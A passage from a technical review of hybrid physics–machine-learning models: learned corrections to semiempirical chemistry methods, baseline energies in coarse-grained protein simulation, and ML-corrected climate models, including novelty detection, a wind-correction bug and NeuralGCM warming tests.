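AIQM1, the version before AIQM2, was weak on reaction barriers and used a different semiempirical baseline. On a standard set of barrier tests, the weighted average error fell from 5.45 kcal/mol with AIQM1 to 2.24 kcal/mol with AIQM2. The new baseline may explain some of this improvement, but the networks also changed.

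New elements are a harder limit. AIQM1 works only for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and Chen and Dral tested AIQM2 only on molecules made of those four. For molecules with other elements, chemists can apply AIQM1 to the core of the molecule and a less accurate method to the rest, so that the network isn't used on elements missing from its training data. *Aitomia* (2025) cites a successor, AIQM3, that covers seven elements. PM6-ML, a corrected method from another group, covers 15. In each case the developers extended the range with new training data, so these methods provide no evidence that a correction transfers to an element absent from that data.

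### Larger molecules, with and without a baseline

Nováček and Řezáč (2025), in *PM6-ML*, tested unusually directly whether a baseline still helps when data are plentiful. PM6-ML adds a dispersion formula and a network to the semiempirical method PM6. The training set contained DFT energies for about 1.1 million arrangements of small molecules. Nováček and Řezáč also trained the same type of network on the same data to predict the whole energy.

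The table gives root-mean-square errors in kcal/mol. The first two columns cover the energy that holds separate molecules together, and the third covers energy differences between conformers, which are different shapes of the same molecule. AIMNet2 and MACE-OFF23 are networks from other groups that learn most or all of the energy. AIMNet2 was trained on about 20 million DFT calculations and has separate terms for long-range forces.

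| Method | Small complexes | Large complexes | Conformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM6 alone | 3.66 | 17.94 | 3.45 |
| PM6 with hand-built corrections | 2.80 | 4.47 | 4.04 |
| GFN2-xTB alone | 1.96 | 2.71 | 2.00 |
| PM6-ML | 0.90 | 4.42 | 0.77 |
| Same network without a baseline | 1.96 | 17.06 | 1.05 |
| MACE-OFF23 | 2.38 | 7.34 | 0.71 |
| AIMNet2 | 1.65 | 40.57 | 1.23 |

Nováček and Řezáč used the large complexes, which have 72 to 177 atoms, to help choose the best of 40 trained versions of each network, so these complexes are not an independent test. They did not use a set of 15 protein–drug models with 283 to 584 atoms for that choice. On this set, PM6-ML's error was 4.8 kcal/mol, about 3% of the average interaction energy, while the same network without a baseline had an error of 52 kcal/mol. AIMNet2's error was 43 kcal/mol, even though it described the fragments of these models well, with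 an error of at most 1.5 kcal/mol for any class of fragment.

The gap between 4.8 and 52 probably overstates what a baseline is worth in general. The network without a baseline had no terms for long-range forces, which matter more as molecules grow. MACE-OFF23 also lacks these terms, but its training data included some larger systems, and its error on the large complexes was much lower. MACE-OFF23 cannot handle charged molecules, so Nováček and Řezáč could not run it on the protein–drug models.

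The correction may also have contributed little to accuracy on the large complexes. PM6 with hand-built corrections did almost as well there as PM6-ML, and uncorrected GFN2-xTB did better than both, although its calculations failed to converge for some of the protein–drug models. The network most clearly improved results for small complexes and conformers. Its inputs cover only the surroundings within 5 ångströms (Å) of each atom, which can be similar in a protein and a small molecule. The physics terms handle longer distances. This fits the exception that Schweidtmann and colleagues allow for additive hybrids, in which the residual's inputs stay within their training range while the baseline extrapolates.

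For conformers, MACE-OFF23 was slightly more accurate than PM6-ML. Twisting a bond mostly affects nearby atoms, and a network with enough data can learn that without a physics baseline. The correction adds fairly little computing time to the baseline. In a simulation with 43 atoms treated quantum-mechanically, *Benchmark of Approximate Quantum Chemical and Machine Learning Potentials* found that PM6-ML took 25% longer than PM6, so the baseline, which a pure network doesn't need, accounted for about 80% of the computing time.

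Built-in physics can also help without an additive correction. *Toward universal excited-state machine-learned potentials* (2026) compares ways of predicting excitation energies, which determine the colours of dyes. One model passes a network's output through a quantum-mechanical structure, and another uses a network to predict the energies directly. The direct model was slightly better on molecules similar to the training set. On 3,875 unfamiliar dyes, however, its error was 0.35 electronvolts, compared with 0.29 for the structured model, and on ladder-shaped molecules it was 0.61, compared with 0.36. Adding related dyes to the training data removed the structured model's advantage on new dyes, where both models' errors fell to 0.17. The ladder-shaped molecules were still unfamiliar after this addition, and the structured model's error on them was 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the direct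 model.

### When the cheap method errs differently

A learned difference is useful on new molecules only if the fast method makes the same kind of error there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured a case in which it apparently didn't. They inverted the arrangement of bonds around certain carbon atoms in their C₇H₁₀O₂ molecules to produce diastereomers, which have the same atoms and bonds as the originals but a different three-dimensional shape. They calculated G4MP2 energies for 3,000 of these diastereomers to check the corrected methods.

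| Correction | Error on molecules like those in training | Error on diastereomers |
|---|---|---|
| B3LYP baseline, 1,000 training molecules | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| PM7 baseline, 5,000 training molecules | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The errors are again in kcal/mol. The correction to B3LYP transferred almost perfectly to the diastereomers. The correction to PM7 had five times as much training data, but its error doubled. PM7's mistakes probably depend on three-dimensional shape in ways that the model could not learn from the training molecules. A different numerical description of the molecules reduced the PM7-based error to about 1 kcal/mol on the original set, but it was still 2.8 on the diastereomers.

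The correction failed less badly on one extreme molecule in the set of 134,000. PM7 underestimated its stability by 86.0 kcal/mol, and the correction reduced that error to 73.9 kcal/mol with 1,000 training molecules and 58.0 with 10,000. It therefore removed only a third of this molecule's error, but more than half of the average error across the set. Presumably PM7 failed in the same way on few of the training molecules.

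Corrected methods can also become much less accurate as molecules grow. Nováček and Řezáč tested AIQM1 and another corrected method, QD-π, on six large complexes with an average interaction energy of 41 kcal/mol. AIQM1 had an error of 19.5 and QD-π 62.4, compared with 6.4 for PM6-ML. On small neutral complexes, the errors of both methods were no more than about 3. The comparison doesn't separate the baselines' errors from the networks', but it shows that not every quantum baseline is enough to make a correction transfer.

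### Baseline energies in molecular simulation

In molecular dynamics, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats. Proteins have so many atoms that researchers often replace groups of them with single beads, which is called coarse-graining. A network can learn the forces between beads from a detailed simulation. But real atoms almost never overlap and bonds almost never stretch to twice their length, so the training data contain no examples of either. The network therefore cannot learn that these arrangements are forbidden, and a simulation that uses it can produce them.

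Wang, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning of coarse-grained Molecular Dynamics Force Fields*, closed the gap with a fixed baseline energy:

U(x) = U₀(x) + U_network(x)

U₀ contains a term ½k(r − r₀)² for each bond of length r and a similar term for each angle between bonds. For the protein they studied, it also contains a repulsion (σ/r)^c between beads that are not close neighbours along the chain, where r is the distance between the two beads. The constant r₀ is the average bond length in the detailed simulation, and k is the thermal energy divided by the variance of the bond length. Stretching a bond five standard deviations beyond its average length therefore takes 12.5 times the thermal energy, so that length is about four millionths as likely as the average. With c = 6, the value they chose for the protein, halving the distance between two beads multiplies their repulsion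 energy by 64.

The baseline's exact values matter little where there are data, because the network can correct them. Far outside the data, the baseline dominates. The networks used tanh units, so their output is bounded and can't cancel a baseline energy that rises without limit. The force is the negative slope of the energy, and the network's output is almost flat there, so the baseline supplies nearly all of the force that pushes the molecule back.

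In a one-dimensional test without the baseline, the network's force faded to zero beyond the data, so a simulation that reached this region could have drifted away. Wang and colleagues then tested alanine dipeptide, a small molecule they represented with five beads. Without the baseline, the simulation matched the detailed one only near the most stable shapes and produced physically impossible structures elsewhere. Its bond lengths varied so widely that the correct distributions looked like narrow spikes on the same graph. With the baseline, bond lengths and angles followed the detailed simulation, and the model reproduced all the main stable shapes.

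The same design worked for chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids. Wang and colleagues reduced almost 6,000 atoms, most of them in the surrounding water, to ten beads, and the protein still folded and unfolded in their simulations. But they trained a separate model for each molecule, so these tests did not show whether the learned part would transfer to new molecules.

Charron, Bonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model*, trained one model for many proteins, using simulations of 50 small protein domains and about 1,200 pairs of very short protein fragments. The model folded proteins outside its training data, including two with 54 and 73 amino acids, starting from fully stretched chains. It also predicted how mutations change the stability of another protein, ubiquitin, with an average error of 1.25 kcal/mol and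 a correlation of 0.63 with experiment.

The four small test proteins never folded with the baseline alone, so folding depended on the network. For two fragments of eight amino acids, which have no stable fold, the baseline's terms for twisting bonds accounted for most of the result, and the network changed little.

Charron and colleagues trained their network to predict almost no correction for distorted structures. They took every 50th frame of their training simulations, shifted the beads at random by about 0.5 Å, and set the target force correction to zero. They chose zero because they had decided that the baseline should dominate there, without calculating the true corrections. A zero-mean Gaussian process would usually have predicted corrections near zero for these structures without the added examples.

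The two studies seem to differ on how carefully a modeller must choose the baseline. *Machine learning for molecular simulation* (2019) says of the earlier model that the baseline's exact form is not essential, because the network can correct it wherever there are data. Charron and colleagues report that their model is "quite sensitive" to any change in the baseline, which they chose only after extensive testing. The difference may come from how each group used its model. Wang and colleagues simulated the same molecules they had trained on, so most of the simulation stayed close to the data. A model for unfamiliar proteins, like Charron and colleagues', probably spends more time where the network can't reliably correct a poor baseline.

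Even the later model makes disordered proteins too compact, and for one of the four small proteins it wrongly predicts that the folded state is less stable than the unfolded one. Charron and colleagues also don't expect it to work at temperatures other than the one in its training data. The energy between beads includes the average effect of the atoms the model leaves out, and that effect changes with temperature even when the beads are in the same positions.

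## Corrections that feed back into a climate simulation

Molecular simulations and climate models both run in a loop, with each step's output feeding into the next. In a molecular simulation, a steep baseline energy can push distorted molecules back toward familiar shapes. Climate models run for years or decades, but parts of the atmosphere recover only slowly from a wrong correction.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and calculates, step by step, how the temperature, humidity and wind in each column change. Thunderstorms are so narrow that a model needs a grid of about 3 km to simulate them directly, and such a model is too slow to cover more than a year or two. Models that simulate longer periods use grids of 50 to 200 km and approximate the storms with formulas called parameterisations, which cause much of the uncertainty in simulated rainfall.

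A group centred on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) has used a 3 km simulation to correct a 200 km model. Each coarse column covers the same area as about 4,000 fine ones. Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, write the corrected model as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)

Here x is the state of one column, f is the coarse model (which also depends on neighbouring columns) and g is a neural network. This is an additive hybrid with the residual applied to the rate of change.

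### Learning from a nudged simulation

To train g, the modellers need to know what correction the coarse model required at each moment. They find out by nudging, which means running the coarse model while continually pulling it toward the fine simulation:

dx/dt = f(x) + (x_fine − x)/τ

Here x_fine is the state of the fine simulation averaged onto the coarse grid, and τ is 3 hours. The second term is the nudging tendency, which the modellers record as training data.

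Suppose the coarse model cools a layer of air 0.2 K per hour too fast. The layer becomes colder than in the fine simulation until the gap reaches 0.6 K. The nudge is then 0.6/3 = 0.2 K per hour, which cancels the coarse model's error, so the gap stops growing. This nudge is the correction the network should learn.

Kwa and colleagues nudged the coarse model for a simulated year and trained networks on about 2.8 million columns. The inputs were each column's temperatures and humidities, the sun's angle, the surface height and the latitude. A second network corrected the sunlight and heat radiation reaching the ground.

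The group also tried a simpler correction that did not depend on the current state. When it added the average nudge for each place and month, the simulations crashed within two weeks. A gentler version, based on the coarse model's average errors, ran for a year but left the errors in temperature and rainfall over land about as large as before. The learned corrections did better, but they depend on the state, so a simulation can move outside the range of states they were trained on.

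### Why a good offline score is not enough

For the offline test, Kwa and colleagues alternated two weeks of training data with a week of validation and test data. The network explained more than 80% of the variation in the corrections near the ground in the tropics, but only 10 to 30% higher up at high latitudes.

All of these columns came from the nudged simulation, which never moved far from the fine one, so the network has seen few states far from it and has had little chance to learn how strongly to correct them. An online run also has no fine simulation to pull the model back.

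A simplified equation shows what the offline test leaves out. Let e be the drift of a layer's temperature away from the states in the training data. The baseline removes drift at a rate a, and the correction is wrong by c on familiar states and by a further b for each degree of drift:

de/dt = c + (b − a)e

The drift levels off at c/(a − b) if b is smaller than a, and grows exponentially if b is larger. With c = 0.1 K per day and a = 0.2 per day, it settles at 0.5 K when b is 0, 1 K when b is 0.1 and 10 K when b is 0.19. The offline test measures only c, so two networks with the same offline score can produce very different climates.

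One of the group's early five-year simulations shows this happening in a single column. The learned heating first set off large temperature waves high in the atmosphere. The air there then drifted colder, and when its temperature fell below the training range, the heating correction suddenly grew. This caused further drift, even near the surface.

Networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, can have similar offline scores but behave differently online. Another team trained 50 networks with comparable offline scores and found that only a small subset supported stable long simulations. In one set of experiments, the AI2 group found that larger networks improved offline scores without making online runs noticeably better. In its year-long experiments, a penalty on the network's weights slightly lowered the offline score but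 was necessary for online stability.

Kwa and colleagues added three safeguards. They capped the corrections at about three times the largest nudge in the training data, applied no correction to the top three of the model's 79 levels, and removed the top 25 levels from the network's inputs. Humidity at those heights can rise and fall with storms below, and a network can wrongly learn that the humidity causes the storms. Such a network may score well offline, but online a small error near the top of the atmosphere can alter the rainfall.

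### A year of corrected weather

Kwa and colleagues trained networks with four random seeds and ran each online for 360 days. None of the simulations crashed. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the average rainfall pattern, in mm per day, measured against the fine simulation.

| Region | Coarse model alone | With correction, best to worst seed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole globe | 1.91 | 1.51 to 1.67 |
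| Land | 1.71 | 1.29 to 1.55 |
| Ocean | 2.05 | 1.64 to 1.79 |

Over land, the error in surface temperature fell by 6 to 26%, depending on the seed. The improvement was consistent from April to September, but in the northern winter two of the four seeds had errors as large as the coarse model's or larger.

The correction also introduced new errors. Air at a pressure of 200 hPa, about 12 km up, became as much as 5 K too warm over most of the globe, and the error was larger at high southern latitudes. The tropical rain belts over the ocean became too dry, and the circulation that carries air between the tropics and subtropics weakened. The corrected model produced too little extreme rain in the tropics, where the coarse model alone had produced too much. Kwa and colleagues describe the new biases as different from the old ones but comparable in size.

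They then ran the network with the lowest surface errors for five years. Its seasonal cycle of rainfall stayed consistent from year to year, so the drift levelled off. But the sea surface temperatures repeated the same average cycle every year, so the run tested long-term stability more than extrapolation. The run also used only the best of the four seeds.

### Switching the correction off

Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, proposed turning the correction off in unfamiliar columns:

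dx/dt = f(x) + η(x) · g(x)

The function η is a novelty detector that equals 1 if a column resembles those in the training data and 0 otherwise. Training it requires only familiar columns, which helps because nobody has a representative set of unfamiliar ones.

One of the two kinds of detector tested, the min-max detector, records the lowest and highest training values at each level and flags a column if any value falls outside those limits. It can miss a column whose values are all within the limits but unusual in combination, such as one with tropical warmth at one height and polar cold just above it.

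The alternative is a one-class support vector machine, which scores a column by its similarity to the training columns xᵢ:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|²)

The fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ and sets most of them to zero, which leaves about 16,000 columns in the sum. Each column has 158 values, for temperature and humidity at 79 levels, which the modellers first rescale to a standard spread. They set γ to 4/79. If a new column differs from a training column by half a standard deviation at every level, the exponential is e⁻² = 0.14, and it drops to e⁻⁸ = 0.0003 if the difference is a full standard deviation. The detector flags a column when its score falls below a cutoff.

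This kind of kernel sum makes a Gaussian-process residual fade to zero away from its data, but here the modellers build the fading separately from the correction.

The group published fuller tests in 2023, using corrections for wind as well as temperature and humidity. The cutoff flagged none of the training columns and 2.6% of other columns from the fine simulation. The table shows errors in the year's average patterns, averaged over four seeds. The 850 hPa level is about 1.5 km up.

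| Simulation | Columns switched off | Temperature at 200 hPa (K) | Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | Rainfall (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model alone | – | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Temperature and humidity corrected | 0% | 2.50 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 3.97 |
| Winds corrected too | 0% | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Same, min-max detector | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
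| Same, support vector detector using temperature | 5% | 2.84 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Same, support vector detector using temperature and humidity | 21% | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

The last version's errors were about 30 to 50% lower than the coarse model's for temperature and rainfall, and 15% lower for water vapour. Without a detector, the full correction had made water vapour and the temperature at 200 hPa less accurate than with no learned correction.

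The min-max detector rarely activated and changed little. The temperature-only detector also missed most of the problem. In the simulation with the worst seed, air at 200 hPa became 5 to 10 K too warm, but the detector still classed most of these temperatures as familiar because weather varies so much. Adding humidity made it flag many more columns, mostly in the tropics, and the temperature error fell sharply even at high latitudes.

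The detector helped poor networks most. It cut errors by up to 60% for the worst seed, depending on the variable, while errors for the best seed stayed low. This fits the feedback explanation. So does a comparison of two simulations that had no detector and differed only in their seed. For the first two months, both stayed closer to the fine simulation than the coarse model did. After 16 weeks, the one with the larger water-vapour error had about twice as many unfamiliar columns as the other.

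These results come from a favourable test, because the online simulations covered the same year as the training data and used the same sea surface temperatures. The group also compared several detector settings on that year. A single year contains few rare events, so the detector may flag real but unusual weather and switch off a useful correction. The detector also roughly doubled the computing time per step.

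### Wind corrections applied upside down

Before the 2023 tests, the group found that its code had been applying the learned wind corrections upside down. One part of the coarse model numbers the 79 levels from the top and another numbers them from the bottom, so the code applied the correction for the air near the ground at the top of the atmosphere, and vice versa.

The error affected the 2022 tests of novelty detection and wind-corrected simulations in four earlier studies. It did not affect every main result, because some studies left the winds out of their preferred model. But *Correcting weather and climate models by machine learning nudged historical simulations*, published in 2021, describes a hybrid that corrected temperature, humidity and horizontal winds together. It ran stably for a year and brought average rainfall closer to observations, although its wind corrections were upside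 down.

In later studies the error did cause visible problems. In *Correcting Coarse-Resolution Weather and Climate Models*, Bretherton, Henn and colleagues (2022) treated wind corrections as optional, and including them led to large temperature errors in the upper air within 40 days. Kwa and colleagues found that such errors grew within a week and eventually made the simulation unstable. Simulations with learned corrections often drift and crash, so it was reasonable to conclude that winds were hard to correct. The group left out the wind corrections and looked for ways to restrain the network.

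Offline tests could not have revealed the mistake, because the network predicted the right corrections and the fault was in the code that added them to the model.

Novelty detection then made the faulty hybrid appear to perform well. The table compares the 2022 results with those from the repaired 2023 version. The 2022 results come from single simulations in which the winds were upside down.

| Simulation | Columns switched off | Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | Rainfall (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
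|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model alone | – | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Winds upside down, no detector (crashed after 38 days) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| Winds upside down, min-max detector | 36% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
| Winds upside down, support vector detector | 51% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |
| Winds the right way up, support vector detector | 21% | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

With the support vector detector, the upside-down hybrid beat the coarse model on all three measures, and its rainfall and water-vapour errors were about the same as the repaired hybrid's. The comparison isn't exact, because the repaired version is an average over four seeds and the group had also weakened the corrections in the upper atmosphere. Still, a reader could not have told from these scores that one of the hybrid's corrections was upside down.

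Sanford and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the detector had let the simulation benefit from wind corrections. In hindsight, it was probably limiting the damage they did. It turned off every correction in half the columns, leaving those to the coarse model alone, and in the rest the temperature and humidity corrections were still the right way up.

In an even more misleading comparison, which used a temperature-only detector, adding the upside-down winds gave lower errors on all three measures than leaving the winds out. This may be because the bad winds made many more columns look unfamiliar, so the detector switched off corrections in 40% of columns instead of 2.5%. That would also have removed some harmful humidity corrections, which had made water vapour less accurate than in the coarse model.

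The min-max detector prevented the crash, but the simulation's error in water vapour was more than three times the coarse model's, so stability alone does not show that a simulation is accurate.

A strong baseline can therefore hide a faulty residual. The coarse model recalculates the winds from pressure and the Earth's rotation at every step, which probably undoes part of a bad correction, and improvements elsewhere can outweigh the remaining error. Similarly, Claes and colleagues found that predictions stayed accurate despite a wrong physical coefficient because a network cancelled the resulting error. In both cases, the hybrid's accuracy was poor evidence that each part was right.

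Once the group turned the corrections the right way up, the corrections no longer made the simulations unstable, and most measures of forecast skill three to seven days ahead improved significantly. Several studies had dropped a useful correction because of the error. A more direct test would probably have found it sooner. For example, the modellers could have fed the recorded nudges through the same code in place of the network's predictions and checked whether the coarse model followed the fine simulation for a few days.

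### Mixing by confidence

A detector that returns only 0 or 1 makes the correction start and stop abruptly. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) replaced the switch with a gradual mixture in the German climate model ICON, on a grid of about 160 km. Their network calculates the effects of storm clouds, a calculation ICON normally does with a conventional parameterisation, the Tiedtke scheme. They trained the network on data from a different climate model, so some of its inputs in ICON are unlike its training data from the start.

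The network has a second set of outputs, which they trained to predict the size of its own error. During a simulation, the program ranks each predicted error against those on the validation data, from 0 for the smallest to 100 for the largest. In the version they studied most closely, the weight λ on the network is 1 up to rank 10, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at rank 60. The model then uses

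λ · network + (1 − λ) · Tiedtke

which is the same as

Tiedtke + λ · (network − Tiedtke)

So this is also an additive hybrid. The Tiedtke scheme is the baseline, and the residual shrinks as the predicted error grows.

The network had the most weight over land and at high latitudes, and less in the moist, unstable air of the tropics, where storms are hardest to predict. Its average weight in ICON was 0.67, compared with the 0.35 expected if ICON's columns had resembled the validation data. The network's predicted errors were therefore smaller in an unfamiliar model than on data like those it was trained on. ICON may produce more columns that are easy to predict, but the network may also be overconfident. Heuer and colleagues raise the possibility of overconfidence after examining their longest simulations, and suggest giving the network less weight.

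This is a weakness of having a network estimate its own error, because the estimate is also an extrapolation when the column is unfamiliar. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate novelty detector might be more reliable then, though their method is easier to build and use.

The table shows the error in average rainfall by latitude, compared with observations, in mm per day.

| Scheme | One year | Twenty years |
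|---|---|---|
| Tiedtke alone | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Mixture | 0.387 | 0.380 |

The mixture's error was 21% below the Tiedtke scheme's over one year, but the two were almost equal over twenty. The researchers had chosen this mixture from many candidates because it had the lowest rainfall error in the one-year test, so some of its advantage there was probably luck. A mixture that gave the network more weight did slightly better over twenty years, at 0.375. The twenty-year mixture also had a smaller average surface temperature bias than the Tiedtke scheme (−0.26 K against 0.5 K), although the Tiedtke scheme did better on some other measures. ICON's developers had tuned it to work with the Tiedtke scheme, which puts any replacement at a disadvantage.

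Mixing didn't make the simulations stable over long periods. The original schemes became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the network's inputs during training, so that small changes in the state had less effect on its output. In the drift equation, this should reduce b but worsen c somewhat, and they did accept a lower offline score. With this training, even the network alone ran for twenty years.

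### When the baseline is the safer choice

Novelty detectors, confidence weights and the classifier that Elsheikh and colleagues used for a distillation column all return the model to its baseline when the residual looks unreliable. All three assume that the baseline is safe in those cases.

The assumption was reasonable for the AI2 group's coarse model, which runs stably for years without any correction. But the coarse model's own errors also take it outside the training range. In a simulation with no learned correction, the detector still flagged about 25% of the columns. Switching the correction off therefore stops the network from pushing a column further outside the training range, but doesn't bring the column back.

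How safe the baseline is also depends on which variable the modeller wants to predict. When the group varied the detector's cutoff, temperature was most accurate with the correction switched off in about 20% of columns, and water vapour with it off in about 60%. The coarse model was relatively good at predicting water vapour and the uncorrected network made it worse, so relying more on the baseline helped.

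The residual may also be least reliable in the conditions where the baseline most needs correcting. In ICON, the mixture relies more on the Tiedtke scheme in very moist air, but with that scheme alone the model produced too little rain at the tropical peak. The mixture still did better overall, so relying more on the baseline was not a mistake there. It would have been a mistake in the oil-well tests when the operator opened the valve in steps.

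A stable simulation is also weak evidence that the model will be accurate in new conditions. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that leading hybrid models became significantly less accurate when tested on seasons absent from their training data. They consider stability a well-developed part of learned climate modelling, but think robustness to changing conditions is poorly understood.

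Heuer and colleagues expect that the network's weight may fall gradually as the climate warms and conditions become less familiar. They regard this as a strength, because the conventional scheme takes over before the network fails badly. But the two schemes have different biases, so part of the simulated climate change could come from the switch between them.

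## Tests of hybrid models in warmer climates

Researchers test how hybrid models extrapolate to warmer climates in two ways. Climate modellers raise the sea surface temperature in a simulation, often by 4 K, and compare the hybrid's results with those of conventional models, because nobody has observed such a climate. Hydrologists train a model on cooler decades and test it on warmer ones. They can check its predictions against measured river flows, but the temperature difference between the two periods is only 1 or 2 °C.

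The atmospheric and river hybrids also use their networks differently. In the atmospheric hybrids, a network calculates heating and moistening that the equations leave out, and the model adds them to its rates of change. In the river hybrids, a network sets the parameters of the equations. If Schweidtmann and colleagues are right that additive corrections extrapolate poorly, the river hybrids should extrapolate better to warmer climates.

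### NeuralGCM

Kochkov and colleagues introduced the Neural General Circulation Model, or NeuralGCM, in 2024. It divides the atmosphere's rate of change into two parts:

dx/dt = D(x) + N(x)

D is the dynamical core, a standard solver for the equations of moving air. It calculates winds, pressure and the transport of heat and moisture, and training does not change it. N is a neural network that calculates the effects of all other processes in a column of air, including clouds, rain and radiation.

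This model adds a network's output to a physics baseline, as the AI2 group's corrected climate model does, but its baseline, a dynamical core, is much less complete. The AI2 group's coarse model ran for years without its correction. A dynamical core has no sunlight or rain, so the network has to supply more than a small correction, and a modeller can't safely switch it off in unfamiliar conditions.

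The first warming tests gave mixed results. Kochkov and colleagues tested NeuralGCM by raising sea surface temperatures by the same amount everywhere. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reproduced several expected features of warming at +1 and +2 K but diverged from physics-based expectations at +4 K. Zhang and Merlis repeated the +2 K test in 2025 and emphasised how much the dynamical core constrained the response. These were all single simulations, in which chance variations in the weather can obscure the effect of warming.

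Chen and colleagues ran ensembles, which are sets of simulations with different starting conditions. They used a version of NeuralGCM trained on reconstructed weather and satellite rainfall from 2001 to 2018. One set covered 36 years, with three runs at each level of warming, and the other covered one year, with 20 runs at each level. In most regions, sea surface temperature rarely varies by more than 2 K from year to year, so they count warming of 3 and 4 K as outside the training range.

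The table shows global averages for each degree of sea surface warming. The air temperature is at a pressure of 1,000 hPa, close to the surface.

| Simulation | Air warming (K per K) | Increase in rainfall (% per K) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven conventional models, +4 K | 1.05 | 3.4 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +2 K | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +4 K | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +1 K | 1.01 | 3.8 |
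| NeuralGCM, one year, +2 K | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +3 K | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +4 K | 0.89 | 3.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that NeuralGCM's global responses closely match those of conventional models, which is fair for rainfall and for modest warming. But with the sea 4 K warmer, the air near the surface warmed by about 3.0 K in NeuralGCM and 4.2 K in the conventional models. The paper's summary figure for air temperature, 0.86, makes this shortfall hard to see because it averages the 36-year runs at +2 and +4 K. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not simulate how the land responds to warming. That doesn't obviously explain why the air warms less per degree of sea warming as the sea gets warmer, which looks more like a network leaving its training range.

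In conventional models, the tropical upper troposphere warms about twice as much as the sea surface, because rising moist air releases more heat as its vapour condenses. NeuralGCM broadly reproduced this. Its pattern of warming had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs between the surface and 100 hPa, about 16 km up, but 0.39 when higher levels were included. NeuralGCM cooled the tropical lower stratosphere too much and, outside the tropics, warmed the air above 250 hPa too much.

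The cooling probably comes from a correlation in the training data. In recent decades, the lower stratosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, mainly because carbon dioxide has risen and ozone has declined. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so the network could only associate the cooling with a warmer surface. In the experiment only the sea was warmer, and Chen and colleagues consider the strong cooling unphysical. The stratosphere also had little influence on training, because the loss constrained the model at only four stratospheric levels, although 11 of the model's 37 levels lie above 100 hPa.

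The fixed core did not stop the error from spreading. Chen and colleagues broke down the heat budget and traced most of the tropical cooling to stronger upward motion, which cools air by expanding it. The core calculates that motion correctly for the heating it is given, so a wrong heating rate from the network can produce a wrong circulation. The coarse grid may also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues did not separate its effects from the network's.

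In the troposphere, NeuralGCM matched the conventional models more closely in temperature than in wind. In the conventional models, the westerly jet stream moved toward the pole by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming in both hemispheres. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet showed no significant shift and the southern jet moved 0.64 degrees toward the equator. NeuralGCM also failed to reproduce the expected weakening of the tropical circulation.

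Agreement with conventional models is also an imperfect standard, because they too use approximate formulas for storms and could share an error. But they agree closely on the direction of the jet shift, and physical theory supports that direction, so a model that moves the southern jet the other way is probably wrong.

### Training in several climates

The most direct remedy is to include warmer climates in the training data. Clark and colleagues (2022) did this by extending the AI2 group's corrections of a 200 km model to several climates, using 25 km simulations as the reference. The warmer climate then lies inside the training range, so good results there would be evidence of interpolation. Liu and O'Gorman (2025) point out in *CERA* that the correction also then depends on the quality of the warm simulations, which observations can hardly check.

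A network trained only on a warm climate can also do well in the present one. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) replaced one component of a French climate model, the heating and drying by deep storm clouds, with a network trained to imitate the original formulas. They trained one version on a year of the present climate and another on a year with the sea 4 K warmer, then ran both online for five years in each climate. All the simulations were stable. The version trained on the warm climate did well in both climates, while the other lost accuracy in the warm one.

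The explanation for this asymmetry, which O'Gorman and Dwyer had proposed in 2018, is that a warmer world still has cool regions. Air columns outside the tropics in the +4 K climate resemble tropical columns today, so the warm data cover much of the present climate, but the present climate has no air columns like those in the +4 K tropics.

### Inputs that stay in range

Another remedy is to choose inputs whose values change little with warming. Specific humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air, is a poor choice because air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming. At +4 K, saturated air holds about 1.07⁴ = 1.31 times as much, so the moistest columns exceed anything in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, has a similar distribution in both climates. Using it is like giving the falling-ball network v² instead of v.

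Germain and colleagues compared absolute and relative humidity as inputs to networks trained only on the present climate. With absolute humidity, the root-mean-square error in average rainfall was 0.65 mm per day in the present climate and 0.98 at +4 K. With relative humidity, the error at +4 K was 0.85. The error in heat radiation leaving the Earth also fell, from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre, but predictions of reflected sunlight were more accurate with absolute humidity. Relative humidity therefore recovered part of the accuracy lost in the warmer climate. The networks still used temperature as an input, and its range also shifts with the climate.

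These tests compared the hybrid model with the same climate model running its original storm formulas, so the errors measure how well the network imitates those formulas at +4 K. The formulas themselves may be wrong in that warmer climate.

Finding suitable inputs by hand takes expertise and trial and error. In 2024, Beucler and colleagues proposed relative humidity together with plume buoyancy, a measure of how readily a rising parcel of air keeps rising. Liu and O'Gorman tried to learn such inputs from data instead. Their method, CERA, has two networks:

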